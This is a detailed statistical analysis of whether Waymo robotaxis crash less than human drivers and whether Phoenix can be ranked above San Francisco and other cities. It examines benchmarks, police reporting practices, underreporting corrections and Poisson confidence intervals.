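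Without Waymo's two adjustments, its cars still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all three cities, and the gap is still much larger in San Francisco than in the other two. Using the 2024 factors to undo the reweighting leaves gaps of about 66% in Phoenix, 86% in San Francisco and 53% in Los Angeles, though this is only approximate because Waymo's driving has shifted since then. Removing the underreporting correction as well reduces the gaps to 49%, 80% and 32%.

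The low Phoenix benchmark also limits how much the city contributes to Waymo's national reduction in injury crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, a reduction of 82%. Phoenix accounted for about a third of the miles but about 15% of the reduction, while San Francisco accounted for 30% of the miles and nearly 60% of the reduction.

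The three more severe outcomes look no better for the headline. Each cell gives Waymo's rate, the human benchmark and the gap.

| | Airbag in any vehicle | Airbag in the Waymo | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.30 / 1.32 / 77.0% | 0.08 / 0.92 / 91.8% | 0.01 / 0.10 / 89.5% |
| San Francisco | 0.32 / 1.93 / 83.7% | 0.06 / 1.13 / 94.6% | 0.02 / 0.39 / 93.9% |
| Los Angeles | 0.28 / 1.23 / 77.1% | 0.00 / 1.00 / 100% | 0.00 / 0.15 / 100% |
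| Austin | 0.24 / 2.32 / 89.8% | 0.05 / 1.95 / 97.6% | 0.00 / 0.17 / 100% |
| Atlanta | 0.23 / 2.77 / 91.6% | not shown | 0.00 / 0.22 / 100% |

Phoenix has the smallest gap in all three columns and the highest rate of crashes that inflated an airbag in the Waymo itself. Ranking Phoenix last on these figures would be as unreliable as ranking it first. For airbags in any vehicle, Phoenix is behind Los Angeles by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and one fewer crash in Phoenix would have reversed their order. For serious injuries, Phoenix's rate is based on one crash, compared with the nine or ten that human drivers would have had. The other two serious-injury crashes were in San Francisco, and a city with none automatically has a gap of 100%.

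### Half a year earlier

The order of the cities has already changed once in 2026. In the edition that ran to December 2025, covering 170.7 million miles, Waymo gave Phoenix the lowest injury crash rate, 0.58, followed by Austin with 0.65. That edition supports the first half of Archer's claim but contradicts the second, because the Phoenix gap was 71% then too, well below San Francisco's 90% and Austin's 80%.

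Subtracting the older edition's figures from the newer edition's gives a rough crash rate for the first half of 2026, assuming Waymo did not revise its earlier counts.

| January to June 2026 | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 10.3 | 4 | 0.39 |
| San Francisco | 28.9 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Phoenix | 23.5 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Los Angeles | 29.2 | 24 | 0.82 |

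San Francisco did slightly better than Phoenix in these six months. The counts are too small to conclude much from that, but Phoenix's good cumulative position comes partly from miles driven in earlier years. Los Angeles is the only city that differs clearly from the others.

San Francisco's injury benchmark also fell 10%, from 7.47 to 6.71, while Phoenix's hardly changed. The reweighting would produce such a drop if Waymo's cars had spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area, though a revision of the underlying human data could have the same effect. Either way, a city's gap can change between editions even if the robotaxis drive no differently.

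The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three over the same six months, although human drivers would have been in about 20 more over the added miles. Either this is a very good safety result, or the count is low partly because of a delay in getting police reports.

### The peer-reviewed papers behind the page

Waymo's researchers have published the comparison twice in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. The injury crash rate was 0.41 per million miles, or about three crashes in total, far too few to draw conclusions about individual cities.

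*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the direct forerunner of today's page, covers the 56.7 million miles Waymo had driven up to January 2025. It added the spatial reweighting and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, and no crash type was significantly more frequent. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

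That result still holds in data through June 2026, in which Waymo counted 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's most common injury crashes are rear-end collisions, of which it had 88 compared with an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues also found a larger reduction in angled collisions than in rear-end ones, but their reduction in angled collisions was much smaller, at 61%. Their count included crashes without injuries.

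The two sources differ more on cyclists. The IIHS paper included only three cyclist crashes and showed no clear advantage for Waymo. Waymo reports nine crashes with injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 expected from human drivers. Part of the difference is that Waymo now has many more miles, but the benchmarks also differ. Per mile, Waymo expects nearly five times as many cyclist crashes from human drivers as the IIHS researchers did. Waymo gives much more weight to dense streets, where there are more cyclists, and adds unreported injuries. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they may not explain the whole gap between the benchmarks, so the 86% figure is less certain than it looks.

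### A company that studies itself

Waymo employees select the crashes, build the benchmarks and write the papers, and the company stands to benefit from favorable results. In a Bloomberg essay, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer Zipper (2026) gave this as one of the main reasons for doubt. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the technology's safety. He found the published numbers promising but objected that outside researchers lacked the raw data and that Waymo decided what to release.

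The complaint about raw data is mostly wrong, because Waymo offers downloads of its mileage by city, the federal report number and outcome of each crash, the human crash counts, and the human and robotaxi miles in each map cell. Anyone can use these files to repeat the reweighting or look up a crash that seems misclassified. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (2026), The Argument's reply to Zipper, noted that the team at Understanding AI regularly reviews the crash reports and has occasionally found errors. Understanding AI's editor, Timothy Lee, could think of nothing obvious that Waymo should add to its crash statistics. He agreed that the analysis would be more credible from someone else, but said no one else had taken it on.

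Outsiders still cannot check Waymo's mileage, but overstated mileage is very unlikely to explain the whole result. Waymo's overall injury rate would match the human benchmark only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. A more plausible concern is that many small choices, such as which injuries to count and how to correct for underreporting, could each favor the company a little.

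In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accept that they should not be the only judges. They call for peer review, data access for independent researchers and joint studies. They also want companies to publish their benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable one afterwards. To their knowledge, only Waymo has released mileage by map cell. Peer review helps check the method, but journal reviewers do not normally audit a company's mileage records.

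Half a year after Zipper's essay, the IIHS paper provided much of the outside check that Lee had found missing. It found an overall reduction in injury crashes of 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's 82%, even though its benchmark was not reweighted or corrected for underreporting. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale," but said the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

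The gap is widest in Phoenix in the IIHS paper but in San Francisco in Waymo's injury figures, so this agreement does not extend to the cities. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measurement in deployed AI systems, used Waymo's first comparison to argue that dividing crashes by miles removes the main fault of raw counts, but that the result still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the driving conditions. An error in a local benchmark matters more in a ranking of cities than in a national average, where it can partly average out.

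### Other objections to the comparison

Liu also told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so comparing them with people who also use highways was "not apples to apples." The freeway exclusion and the reweighting address much of this objection, but they don't account for the mix of faster and slower streets within each map cell.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag figures help check the effect of empty cars. If empty seats explained most of the injury result, the injury gap should be clearly wider than the airbag gap. Both are 82%, and the injury gap is the smaller of the two without the underreporting correction, which Waymo applies only to injuries. Airbag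 crashes are more severe on average, so the test is imperfect, but the result fits the modest effect of empty cars in the IIHS data.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argued that no safety claim is complete without information on how much help the cars get from remote staff. Waymo responded, according to Zipper, that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry standards. But an audit of working practices does not measure how often the staff prevent crashes. The published crash rates therefore reflect both the cars and their remote staff, and they might not hold if each employee had to help many more cars.

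Koopman also wanted companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a new version could be much better or worse than the old one. Waymo pools all versions to get enough miles, but the difference between its two 2026 editions allows a rough check on the newer software. In the four cities that appear in both, the injury rate was about 0.59 per million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.71 up to the end of 2025. The newer software shows no sign of being worse on average, though this is little help in predicting how future updates will perform.

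The dispute over Waymo's death rate was about how to count crashes involving several vehicles. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and neither appeared to be Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this was a higher death rate than the average for American drivers, which is about one death per 80 million miles. But his calculation assigned each death in full to Waymo, while the human figure counts a death only once, even if several cars were in the crash. The Argument estimated that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles, compared with every 64 million for Waymo. Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

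These results differ by a factor of four, and all of them depend on two crashes. Koopman, Raifman and Waymo agree that its cars have not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman estimates that this would take around 2 billion miles.

Zipper calculated that if robotaxis were 20% safer than human drivers but led to 30% more driving, crashes would rise by 4%. Waymo replies that with its results, total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. Whether crashes rise depends on how many robotaxi miles replace each human mile, which neither figure measures. If robotaxis' injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than about 5.6 miles for every mile that people stopped driving. In Phoenix, where the rate is 71% lower, the limit would be about 3.5 miles. Even a fleet that runs empty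 half the time should stay below that limit when it replaces car trips, but a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk because it replaces no human driving.

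## Why the human benchmark differs from city to city

Phoenix has the largest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the IIHS paper, but ranks fourth of five in Waymo's injury figures. In both sources, the human benchmarks for Phoenix and San Francisco differ more than Waymo's crash rates do. Those benchmarks depend on which crashes the local police record, which streets the researchers include and how well the state estimates mileage.

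### Splitting the difference between two gaps

In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate is 1.10 ÷ 4.63 = 0.24 in Phoenix and 1.56 ÷ 2.40 = 0.65 in San Francisco, which is 2.74 times as high. Waymo's rate is 1.42 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, the human rate is 1.93 times as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco, and multiplying the two gives 2.74. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each part gets a share:

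ln 2.74 = ln 1.42 + ln 1.93

1.01 = 0.35 + 0.66

About a third of the difference therefore comes from Waymo's rates and two thirds from the human rates. The difference between Phoenix and Los Angeles is much smaller, and the human rates account for nearly three quarters of it.

Waymo's crash rate is 76% below the human benchmark in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, a difference of 41 percentage points. Using Phoenix's benchmark for both cities would raise San Francisco's figure to 66% and shrink the difference to 10 points. Using San Francisco's benchmark for both would lower Phoenix's figure to 54% and shrink the difference to 19 points. Phoenix would stay ahead either way because Waymo's crash rate is lower there.

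The benchmark crash rate per mile for human drivers is nearly twice as high in Phoenix as in the San Francisco area. Splitting the crashes by severity makes it hard to believe that the true rates differ that much.

| | Injury or fatal crashes | Other crashes | Injury or fatal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 3.28 | 29% |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.26 | 44% |
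| Austin | 1.44 | 2.04 | 41% |

*Human crash involvements per million miles, calculated from the counts and mileage in the IIHS paper.*

Human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco have injury crashes at nearly the same rate. Almost all of the difference in their overall crash rates comes from crashes without a recorded injury, which are about three times as frequent in the Phoenix records. A larger share of these crashes probably reaches the state database in Phoenix, though drivers there might actually have three times as many.

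### What the police write down

One possible reason is the damage threshold for reporting a crash, which Teoh and colleagues give as $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. A lower threshold would add more minor crashes to the Arizona records, raising the human benchmark and widening the Phoenix gap. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this, and they mention a sensitivity analysis without giving its result. Scanlon and colleagues also use the $300 figure, citing a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe and colleagues.

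The $300 figure doesn't match Arizona's law on police reports. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-667. Written accident report; definition*, an officer who investigates a crash must complete a full report if it involved an injury, a citation or more than $2,000 in damage. For lesser crashes, the officer completes only part of the report. The previous threshold was $1,000, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill that raised it. The new limit also applied in Phoenix for most of the study period. The Phoenix Police Department's *Traffic Accident Investigation* (2021), an order revised that August, generally requires no crash report for damage of $2,000 or less, unless there was an injury, a citation or something else serious, such as drunk driving.

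The $300 limit may be an older one, or may apply to something other than police reports. But if Phoenix police used a threshold twice as high as California's, it cannot explain why Phoenix has so many recorded crashes.

Police practice is a better explanation. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO9.02 "Vehicle Crashes"*, officers need not investigate or report a crash that caused only property damage, however expensive, with exceptions including hit-and-runs, suspected drunk driving and damage to city property. Officers who come to a crash without injuries are supposed to tell the drivers that the department does not report such crashes, and to write a report only if someone insists. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) put this version into force in October 2023, but the exemption already appears in the previous text, which the department marked up when it drafted the revision.

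Suppose two sober drivers collide and cause $8,000 in damage, but nobody is hurt and both drivers stay at the scene. Police who investigate must complete a crash report in Phoenix but not in San Francisco.

Phoenix police don't go to every crash either. Under their order, an officer goes if, for example, someone is hurt, a driver seems impaired, the drivers are arguing, traffic is badly blocked or a car needs a tow. Police don't write a report on a crash without injuries if someone reports it too late for officers to reconstruct the scene. Both metropolitan areas also include suburbs with their own police, whose practices may differ.

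California's state database is also missing some crashes. Police agencies must send it their injury crashes but not those with only property damage, and the California Highway Patrol warns that some agencies send only part of these or none. Scanlon and colleagues could not establish whether San Francisco and Los Angeles were among these agencies, but their figures for 2022 suggest that many crashes are missing. Injury crashes made up 29% of police-reported involvements both nationally and in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, but 46% in Los Angeles County and 68% in San Francisco County. Phoenix's records therefore look normal, and the California benchmarks are probably too low.

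Local police reporting practices affect the IIHS comparison because the researchers counted robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, even if local police would not have recorded them. A crash that San Francisco police would not have recorded can therefore count against Waymo, while the same crash between two human drivers never enters the benchmark. This makes Waymo's advantage in San Francisco look smaller than it is.

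If injury and fatal crashes made up 29% of the total in every city, as they do in the Phoenix records, San Francisco's human benchmark would rise from 2.40 to about 4.4, and its gap from 35% to 64%. In Los Angeles the benchmark would rise to about 6.0 and the gap to 81%, which is wider than the 76% in Phoenix. This correction is rough because slow traffic in a dense city may cause a different mix of injury and damage-only crashes. Still, Phoenix's lead over Los Angeles is small enough that a plausible difference in police records could explain it.

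San Francisco's order also requires officers to document every crash of an autonomous vehicle, with or without injuries. This does not change Waymo's rate, because Teoh and colleagues did not count robotaxi crashes from police records. But it weakens their check on their own coding, which compared their decisions with signs of police involvement. In San Francisco, where 60% of the incidents in their sample happened, a police report on a robotaxi may be weak evidence of how serious the crash was.

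### Crashes that nobody reports

Many drivers never call the police after a crash. To correct its injury benchmarks for this, Waymo uses an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The estimate comes from Blincoe and colleagues, who combined a telephone survey, insurance records and police data. They also estimated that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. In 2016, Blanco and colleagues used recordings from cars fitted with cameras and sensors to estimate that 84% of property-damage crashes above $1,500 go unreported.

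Scanlon and colleagues applied both estimates to the same police records, using the 32% for injury crashes each time.

| | Maricopa (Phoenix) | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| All crashes, if 60% of property-damage crashes are unreported | 9.43 | 10.49 | 6.84 |
| All crashes, if 84% are unreported | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

*Human crash involvements per million miles by county in 2022, for passenger vehicles off the freeways.*

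San Francisco has the highest human crash rate if 60% of property-damage crashes are assumed to go unrecorded, but Phoenix has the highest if the estimate is 84%. The lower estimate multiplies every recorded property-damage crash by 2.5 and the higher one by 6.25, so a higher estimate adds most in the county that records the most such crashes. Neither estimate corrects for local differences in police practice, because both assume that the same share of crashes is missing everywhere. Scanlon and colleagues consider these benchmarks the least certain and recommend comparing more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag inflates.

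Police also miss some serious injuries. San Francisco's public health department compared hospital records with police reports and found no report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 27% of moderate injuries and 6% of serious ones go unreported nationally. The definitions of injury differ, but San Francisco police may well miss more than the 32% of injuries that Waymo assumes for every city. In that case, Waymo's injury benchmark for San Francisco would be too low even after the correction, and an accurate one would exceed Phoenix's by even more.

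### San Francisco with Oakland

The IIHS benchmarks use the Census Bureau's urbanized areas. San Francisco's includes Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County during the study period. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it. They add that county mileage would have required further assumptions and a lot of time.

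The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco mostly describes driving in places where Waymo was not operating. In 2022, people drove about 8.2 billion non-freeway miles in the whole urbanized area, according to the mileage that Teoh and colleagues used. Scanlon and colleagues put the figure for San Francisco County at 862 million, or about a tenth. Yet the county had about 30% of the area's injury crash involvements. Its rate was 3.98 per million miles, compared with roughly 1.1 in the rest of the area. These figures are approximate because the county numbers include only passenger vehicles.

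In Phoenix, the choice of boundary hardly affects the injury rate. The urbanized area had 25.9 billion miles of driving in 2022 and an injury rate of 1.21, while Maricopa County had 24.9 billion miles and a rate of 1.24.

Changing only the boundary nearly eliminates Phoenix's lead over San Francisco. Comparing the IIHS robotaxi rates with the county rates for police-reported crashes (4.31 and 5.86) gives a gap of 74% in Phoenix and 73% in San Francisco. These figures don't correct for the property-damage crashes that San Francisco police leave out. The county rates cover only 2022, while the study runs to 2024, but the effect of using different years would be small compared with the effect of the boundary.

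### A doubtful year of mileage

A human crash rate can also be wrong because the mileage used to calculate it is wrong. In the federal data for Phoenix, non-freeway driving fell 18%, from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024. Police-reported crash involvements fell by less than 1%, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In the San Francisco area, mileage rose 29% while crashes fell slightly, so the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03.

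People in Phoenix probably did not suddenly drive so much less and crash just as often. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states report mileage, but they used the numbers as they were.

Both changes make Phoenix look better by widening its gap and narrowing San Francisco's. For 2024 alone, the gap is 83% in Phoenix and 31% in San Francisco. If mileage had stayed at its 2023 level in both areas, the gaps would have been 79% and 46%. The effect over the whole period is smaller because it includes earlier years. Phoenix's gap would have been 75% instead of 76%, and San Francisco's 41% instead of 35%. This is consistent with Teoh and colleagues' statement that the odd mileage did not change their conclusions, but a claim about how Phoenix's gap changed from year to year would be unreliable.

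*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by not using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in the federal robotaxi reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. But this comparison cannot show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people, and the national sample cannot provide benchmarks for individual cities.

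### Why the order of the cities reverses

Multiplying Waymo's injury benchmarks by 0.68 removes the correction for underreporting and makes them more comparable with those from IIHS.

| Human injury benchmark | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, urbanized area | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| Scanlon and colleagues, county, 2022 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
| Waymo, without underreporting correction | 1.33 | 4.56 | 1.69 |
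| Waymo, as published | 1.95 | 6.71 | 2.49 |

*Crash involvements per million miles.*

The IIHS benchmark and Waymo's uncorrected one match exactly in Phoenix and nearly match in Los Angeles. The exact match is partly luck, since only Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the districts where its cars drive. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the IIHS benchmark. Most of the difference comes from Waymo using the county instead of the whole urbanized area, which raises the figure from 1.27 to 3.98. Waymo's reweighting by district then raises it to 4.56.

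The next table combines each set of robotaxi injury rates with each set of human benchmarks, again without the underreporting correction.

| Robotaxi rates | Human benchmark | Phoenix gap | San Francisco gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | IIHS | 81% | 76% |
| IIHS | Waymo | 81% | 93% |
| Waymo | IIHS | 58% | 47% |
| Waymo | Waymo | 58% | 85% |

Phoenix has the widest gap between robotaxi and human crash rates when the human benchmark comes from IIHS, but San Francisco does when it comes from Waymo. This holds whichever robotaxi rates are used, because the two sources' estimates of how often people in San Francisco crash differ.

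The county benchmark is clearly the better match for the streets where Waymo drove during the IIHS study. Waymo's service area has since grown, but the company's reweighting is meant to account for that. The evidence therefore favors a wider injury gap in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

San Francisco's 90% gap may still overstate its lead over Phoenix. In the 2022 county figures, human drivers in San Francisco had 3.2 times Phoenix's rate of injury crashes but only 1.4 times its rate of airbag crashes. Part of the difference is probably due to San Francisco's many pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hurt without an airbag inflating. Recording could also explain some of it, because under San Francisco's police order a complaint of pain counts as an injury, while an airbag crash in which nobody complains may go unreported. Waymo's gap with human drivers is 19 percentage points wider in San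 Francisco than in Phoenix for injury crashes, but only 7 points wider for airbag crashes.

### A ranking from dashboard cameras

In 2022 the camera company Nexar ranked human drivers in 11 large US cities without using police records. Streetsblog USA reported that the company analyzed 278 million miles of footage from tens of thousands of dashboard cameras and found 4,584 collisions, including minor ones that drivers do not always report. Phoenix had the fewest collisions per mile. San Francisco had the second most, after Philadelphia, and the most near-collisions.

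This is the reverse of the IIHS benchmarks, in which Phoenix drivers crash nearly twice as often as those in the San Francisco area. It fits Scanlon and colleagues' county figures much better, where human drivers in San Francisco have higher rates than those in Phoenix of police-reported crashes and of crashes involving injury, airbag deployment, towing or death.

Freeways are unlikely to explain the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco in Nexar's figures, which, unlike the robotaxi benchmarks, do not seem to exclude them. Streetsblog USA thought Phoenix did well mainly because so much of its traffic uses freeways, where cars can go for miles without meeting cross traffic. But in Scanlon and colleagues' mileage data, freeways carried 55% of passenger-vehicle miles in San Francisco County and 37% in Maricopa County. A more serious limitation of Nexar's figures is that people with its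 cameras, many of whom drive for a living, may not drive like everyone else.

Phoenix has few collisions per mile, but its death rate from car crashes in 2020 was 12.4 per 100,000 residents, compared with 3.4 in San Francisco. It was also the deadliest city for pedestrians on Nexar's list. Deaths per resident depend partly on how much people drive, and Phoenix is much more dependent on cars. On non-freeway roads in 2022, 24 vehicles were in fatal crashes per billion miles driven in Maricopa County, compared with 40 in San Francisco County, though the San Francisco figure is based on only 34 vehicles. Police record nearly every fatal crash, so missing reports cannot explain this difference.

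### Is the average driver good enough?

The benchmarks include drunk, tired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog USA called this bar "way too low" in its article on the IIHS study. It argued that "safer than humans" was better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard." It preferred to compare cars with public transit, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at 10 times the rate of transit riders. It also pointed out that a crash count leaves out robotaxis that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles.

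Teoh and colleagues had addressed part of this objection in their paper. They wrote that whether robotaxis do better than the average driver and how they compare with a person driving well are separate questions, but that "both are legitimate research questions." They also defended the simple average as quick to calculate and easy to use. Harkey, the president of IIHS, treated human weaknesses as part of the case for the technology, describing drivers as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention."

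The average human crash rate is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of human driving. It is less suitable for deciding how well robotaxis should drive before a city allows them on the road, because the average includes drunk drivers and few people would accept a taxi driver who was only slightly better than that.

Scanlon and colleagues describe some stricter benchmarks. One is a driver who always pays attention and responds consistently to an imminent collision. Another, proposed by the researcher Noah Goodall, adjusts crash rates to represent a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Researchers could also compare robotaxis only with newer cars that have modern safety features. Scanlon and colleagues accept that such benchmarks may be closer to what society expects of a robotaxi, but note that these comparisons do not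 measure its effect on current road safety.

A stricter standard than the average driver would matter most where the measured gap between Waymo and human drivers is small. Suppose a careful driver had 40% fewer crashes than average. By the IIHS figures, that driver would have 1.44 crash involvements per million miles in San Francisco, slightly fewer than Waymo's 1.56. In Phoenix, the same driver would have 2.78, still far more than Waymo's 1.10. But the San Francisco result depends on the benchmark that includes Oakland. With the county rate of 5.86, the careful driver would have 3.5, also far more than Waymo.

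A careful driver's crash rate can also fall only so far below average, because other people cause some of that driver's crashes. A benchmark that left out drunk drivers would still include the crashes in which they hit careful drivers.

Robotaxis could also be compared with professional drivers, whose rides they often replace. A 2023 study by Flannagan and colleagues, based mostly on ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, found 64.9 crashes per million miles, while Scanlon and colleagues estimated 10.5 to 17.6 for all drivers there. The Flannagan study identified crashes from vehicle motion and insurance claims, and it is unclear how light a contact it counted, so the gap doesn't mean ride-hailing drivers are four to six times as dangerous. A robotaxi company that used the higher rate as a benchmark would look far better than it should.

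## Whether the cities can be ranked

Even if every number in the IIHS paper is right, Phoenix could have come first by luck because the number of robotaxi crashes is small. Better police records and benchmarks would not remove this problem.

The intervals and tests below are new calculations from published crash counts and mileage. Teoh and colleagues give confidence intervals by crash type but not by city, and neither they nor Waymo test one city's robotaxi crash rate against another's.

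### How chance affects a crash count

A Waymo in Phoenix drove about 900,000 miles for each police-reportable crash. Whether a particular mile ends in a crash depends on many small accidents of timing, so the same fleet could drive the same distance again, equally well, and finish with a different count. Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have μ crashes on average over a given distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is:

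P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Teoh and colleagues counted 31 crashes in Phoenix. If the true average were also 31, the chance of getting exactly that count would be only 7%. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, here 5.6, so 26 or 37 crashes would also have been ordinary.

The model allows some miles to be more dangerous than others, because adding Poisson counts from easy and hard streets gives another Poisson count. But it assumes that crashes are independent. A collision between two cars of the same fleet violates this assumption because it adds two involvements at once. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in the spring of 2023. If such collisions are that rare, they make the intervals only slightly too narrow.

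In practice the count is known and the average is not, so the calculation has to run backwards. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the average at which a count of n or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper end is the average at which a count of n or fewer would have that probability. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* obtains both limits from another standard distribution, the chi-square:

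lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n) ÷ 2

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) ÷ 2

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. For 31 crashes the limits are 21.1 and 44.0. Dividing them by 28.2 million miles gives 0.75 and 1.56 crashes per million miles.

Health departments have the same problem with rates of rare deaths. The *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* gives factors for turning a rate based on few events into a range. For two events, the rate is multiplied by 0.121 for the low end and 3.612 for the high end. Austin's rate of 3.60 crashes per million miles is based on two crashes, so its range is 0.44 to 13.0.

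| | Crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.56 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43 to 2.53 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01 to 2.30 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44 to 13.0 |

*Rates are crash involvements per million miles, calculated from the IIHS data.*

The rate for all four cities together, 1.28, lies inside all of these intervals, so the data are compatible with Waymo's cars having the same underlying crash rate in every city. They are also compatible with large differences between cities, especially where the counts are smallest.

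### Testing two cities against each other

The intervals for two rates can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is better to test the difference directly. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) describes the usual test, which treats the total number of events as fixed and is based only on how they divide between the two groups.

If robotaxis in two cities have the same underlying rate, each crash falls in one city or the other in proportion to the miles driven there. The number in one city then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives the general formula for the weight, which in terms of cities and miles is:

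share of crashes in city A = r × miles in A ÷ (r × miles in A + miles in B)

The letter r stands for the rate in A divided by the rate in B. It equals 1 if the rates are the same.

Phoenix and Los Angeles had 37 crashes between them, and Phoenix had 84.5% of their combined miles. If the two cities had equal crash rates, the expected number of crashes in Phoenix would be 31.3. The actual number was 31, so the IIHS data contain no evidence that Waymo's cars crash less in Phoenix than in Los Angeles. The data don't show that the rates are equal either, because solving the formula for r gives a 95% interval for the Los Angeles rate that runs from about a third of the Phoenix rate to 2.6 times the Phoenix rate.

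San Francisco is a more serious test, since its rate is 42% higher than Phoenix's. If the rates were equal, 35.7 of the two cities' 56 crashes would be expected in Phoenix, but Teoh and colleagues counted 31. Chance alone would produce a split at least this far from the expected one, in either direction, about 24% of the time. Less cautious versions of the test give about 19%, still far above the usual 5% threshold. The interval for San Francisco's rate runs from 0.8 to 2.5 times that of Phoenix. San Francisco's dense streets are a good reason to expect a higher rate there, and the difference may well be real, but 56 crashes are too few to establish it.

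Chance could explain even Austin's crash rate, which is more than three times that of Phoenix. If robotaxis in both cities had the same underlying rate, Austin's would still have had two or more of the 33 combined crashes about 13% of the time.

David Kidd said much the same two months before Archer's story, in KJZZ's *Study shows Waymos get in 68% fewer crashes than humans* (2026). Asked why the numbers were better in Phoenix, Kidd replied that the study had only 64 Waymo narratives across all its areas. "We can't put any strength behind a claim like that," Kidd said of ranking Phoenix above the other cities. Kidd added that the researchers were looking at the crashes together and at what they meant for safety as a whole.

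The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers across all the cities combined is much stronger than the evidence for ranking the cities. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over their 50 million miles instead of 64, and the chance of having so few would be far below one in a billion billion. The difference also holds in three cities taken separately. The top of Waymo's interval is well below the local human benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and just below it in San Francisco, at 2.30 compared with 2.40.

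Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is easier than comparing robotaxis in two cities, partly because the difference is so large and partly because the human benchmark has so little random error. Waymo's example with airbag crashes shows that once the benchmark includes 100 million miles of human driving, adding more miles makes almost no difference to the confidence interval. A comparison between two cities relies on two small robotaxi crash counts, and more human data would not make it more precise.

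### Chance and the gap

In the IIHS paper, the crash rate of Waymo's cars was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. The difference between these two gaps is statistically significant, although the difference between the two cities' robotaxi crash rates is not. If Waymo's percentage advantage were the same in both cities, the IIHS benchmarks would imply that 43 of the 56 crashes happened in Phoenix. Only 31 did, and chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 2,000 times.

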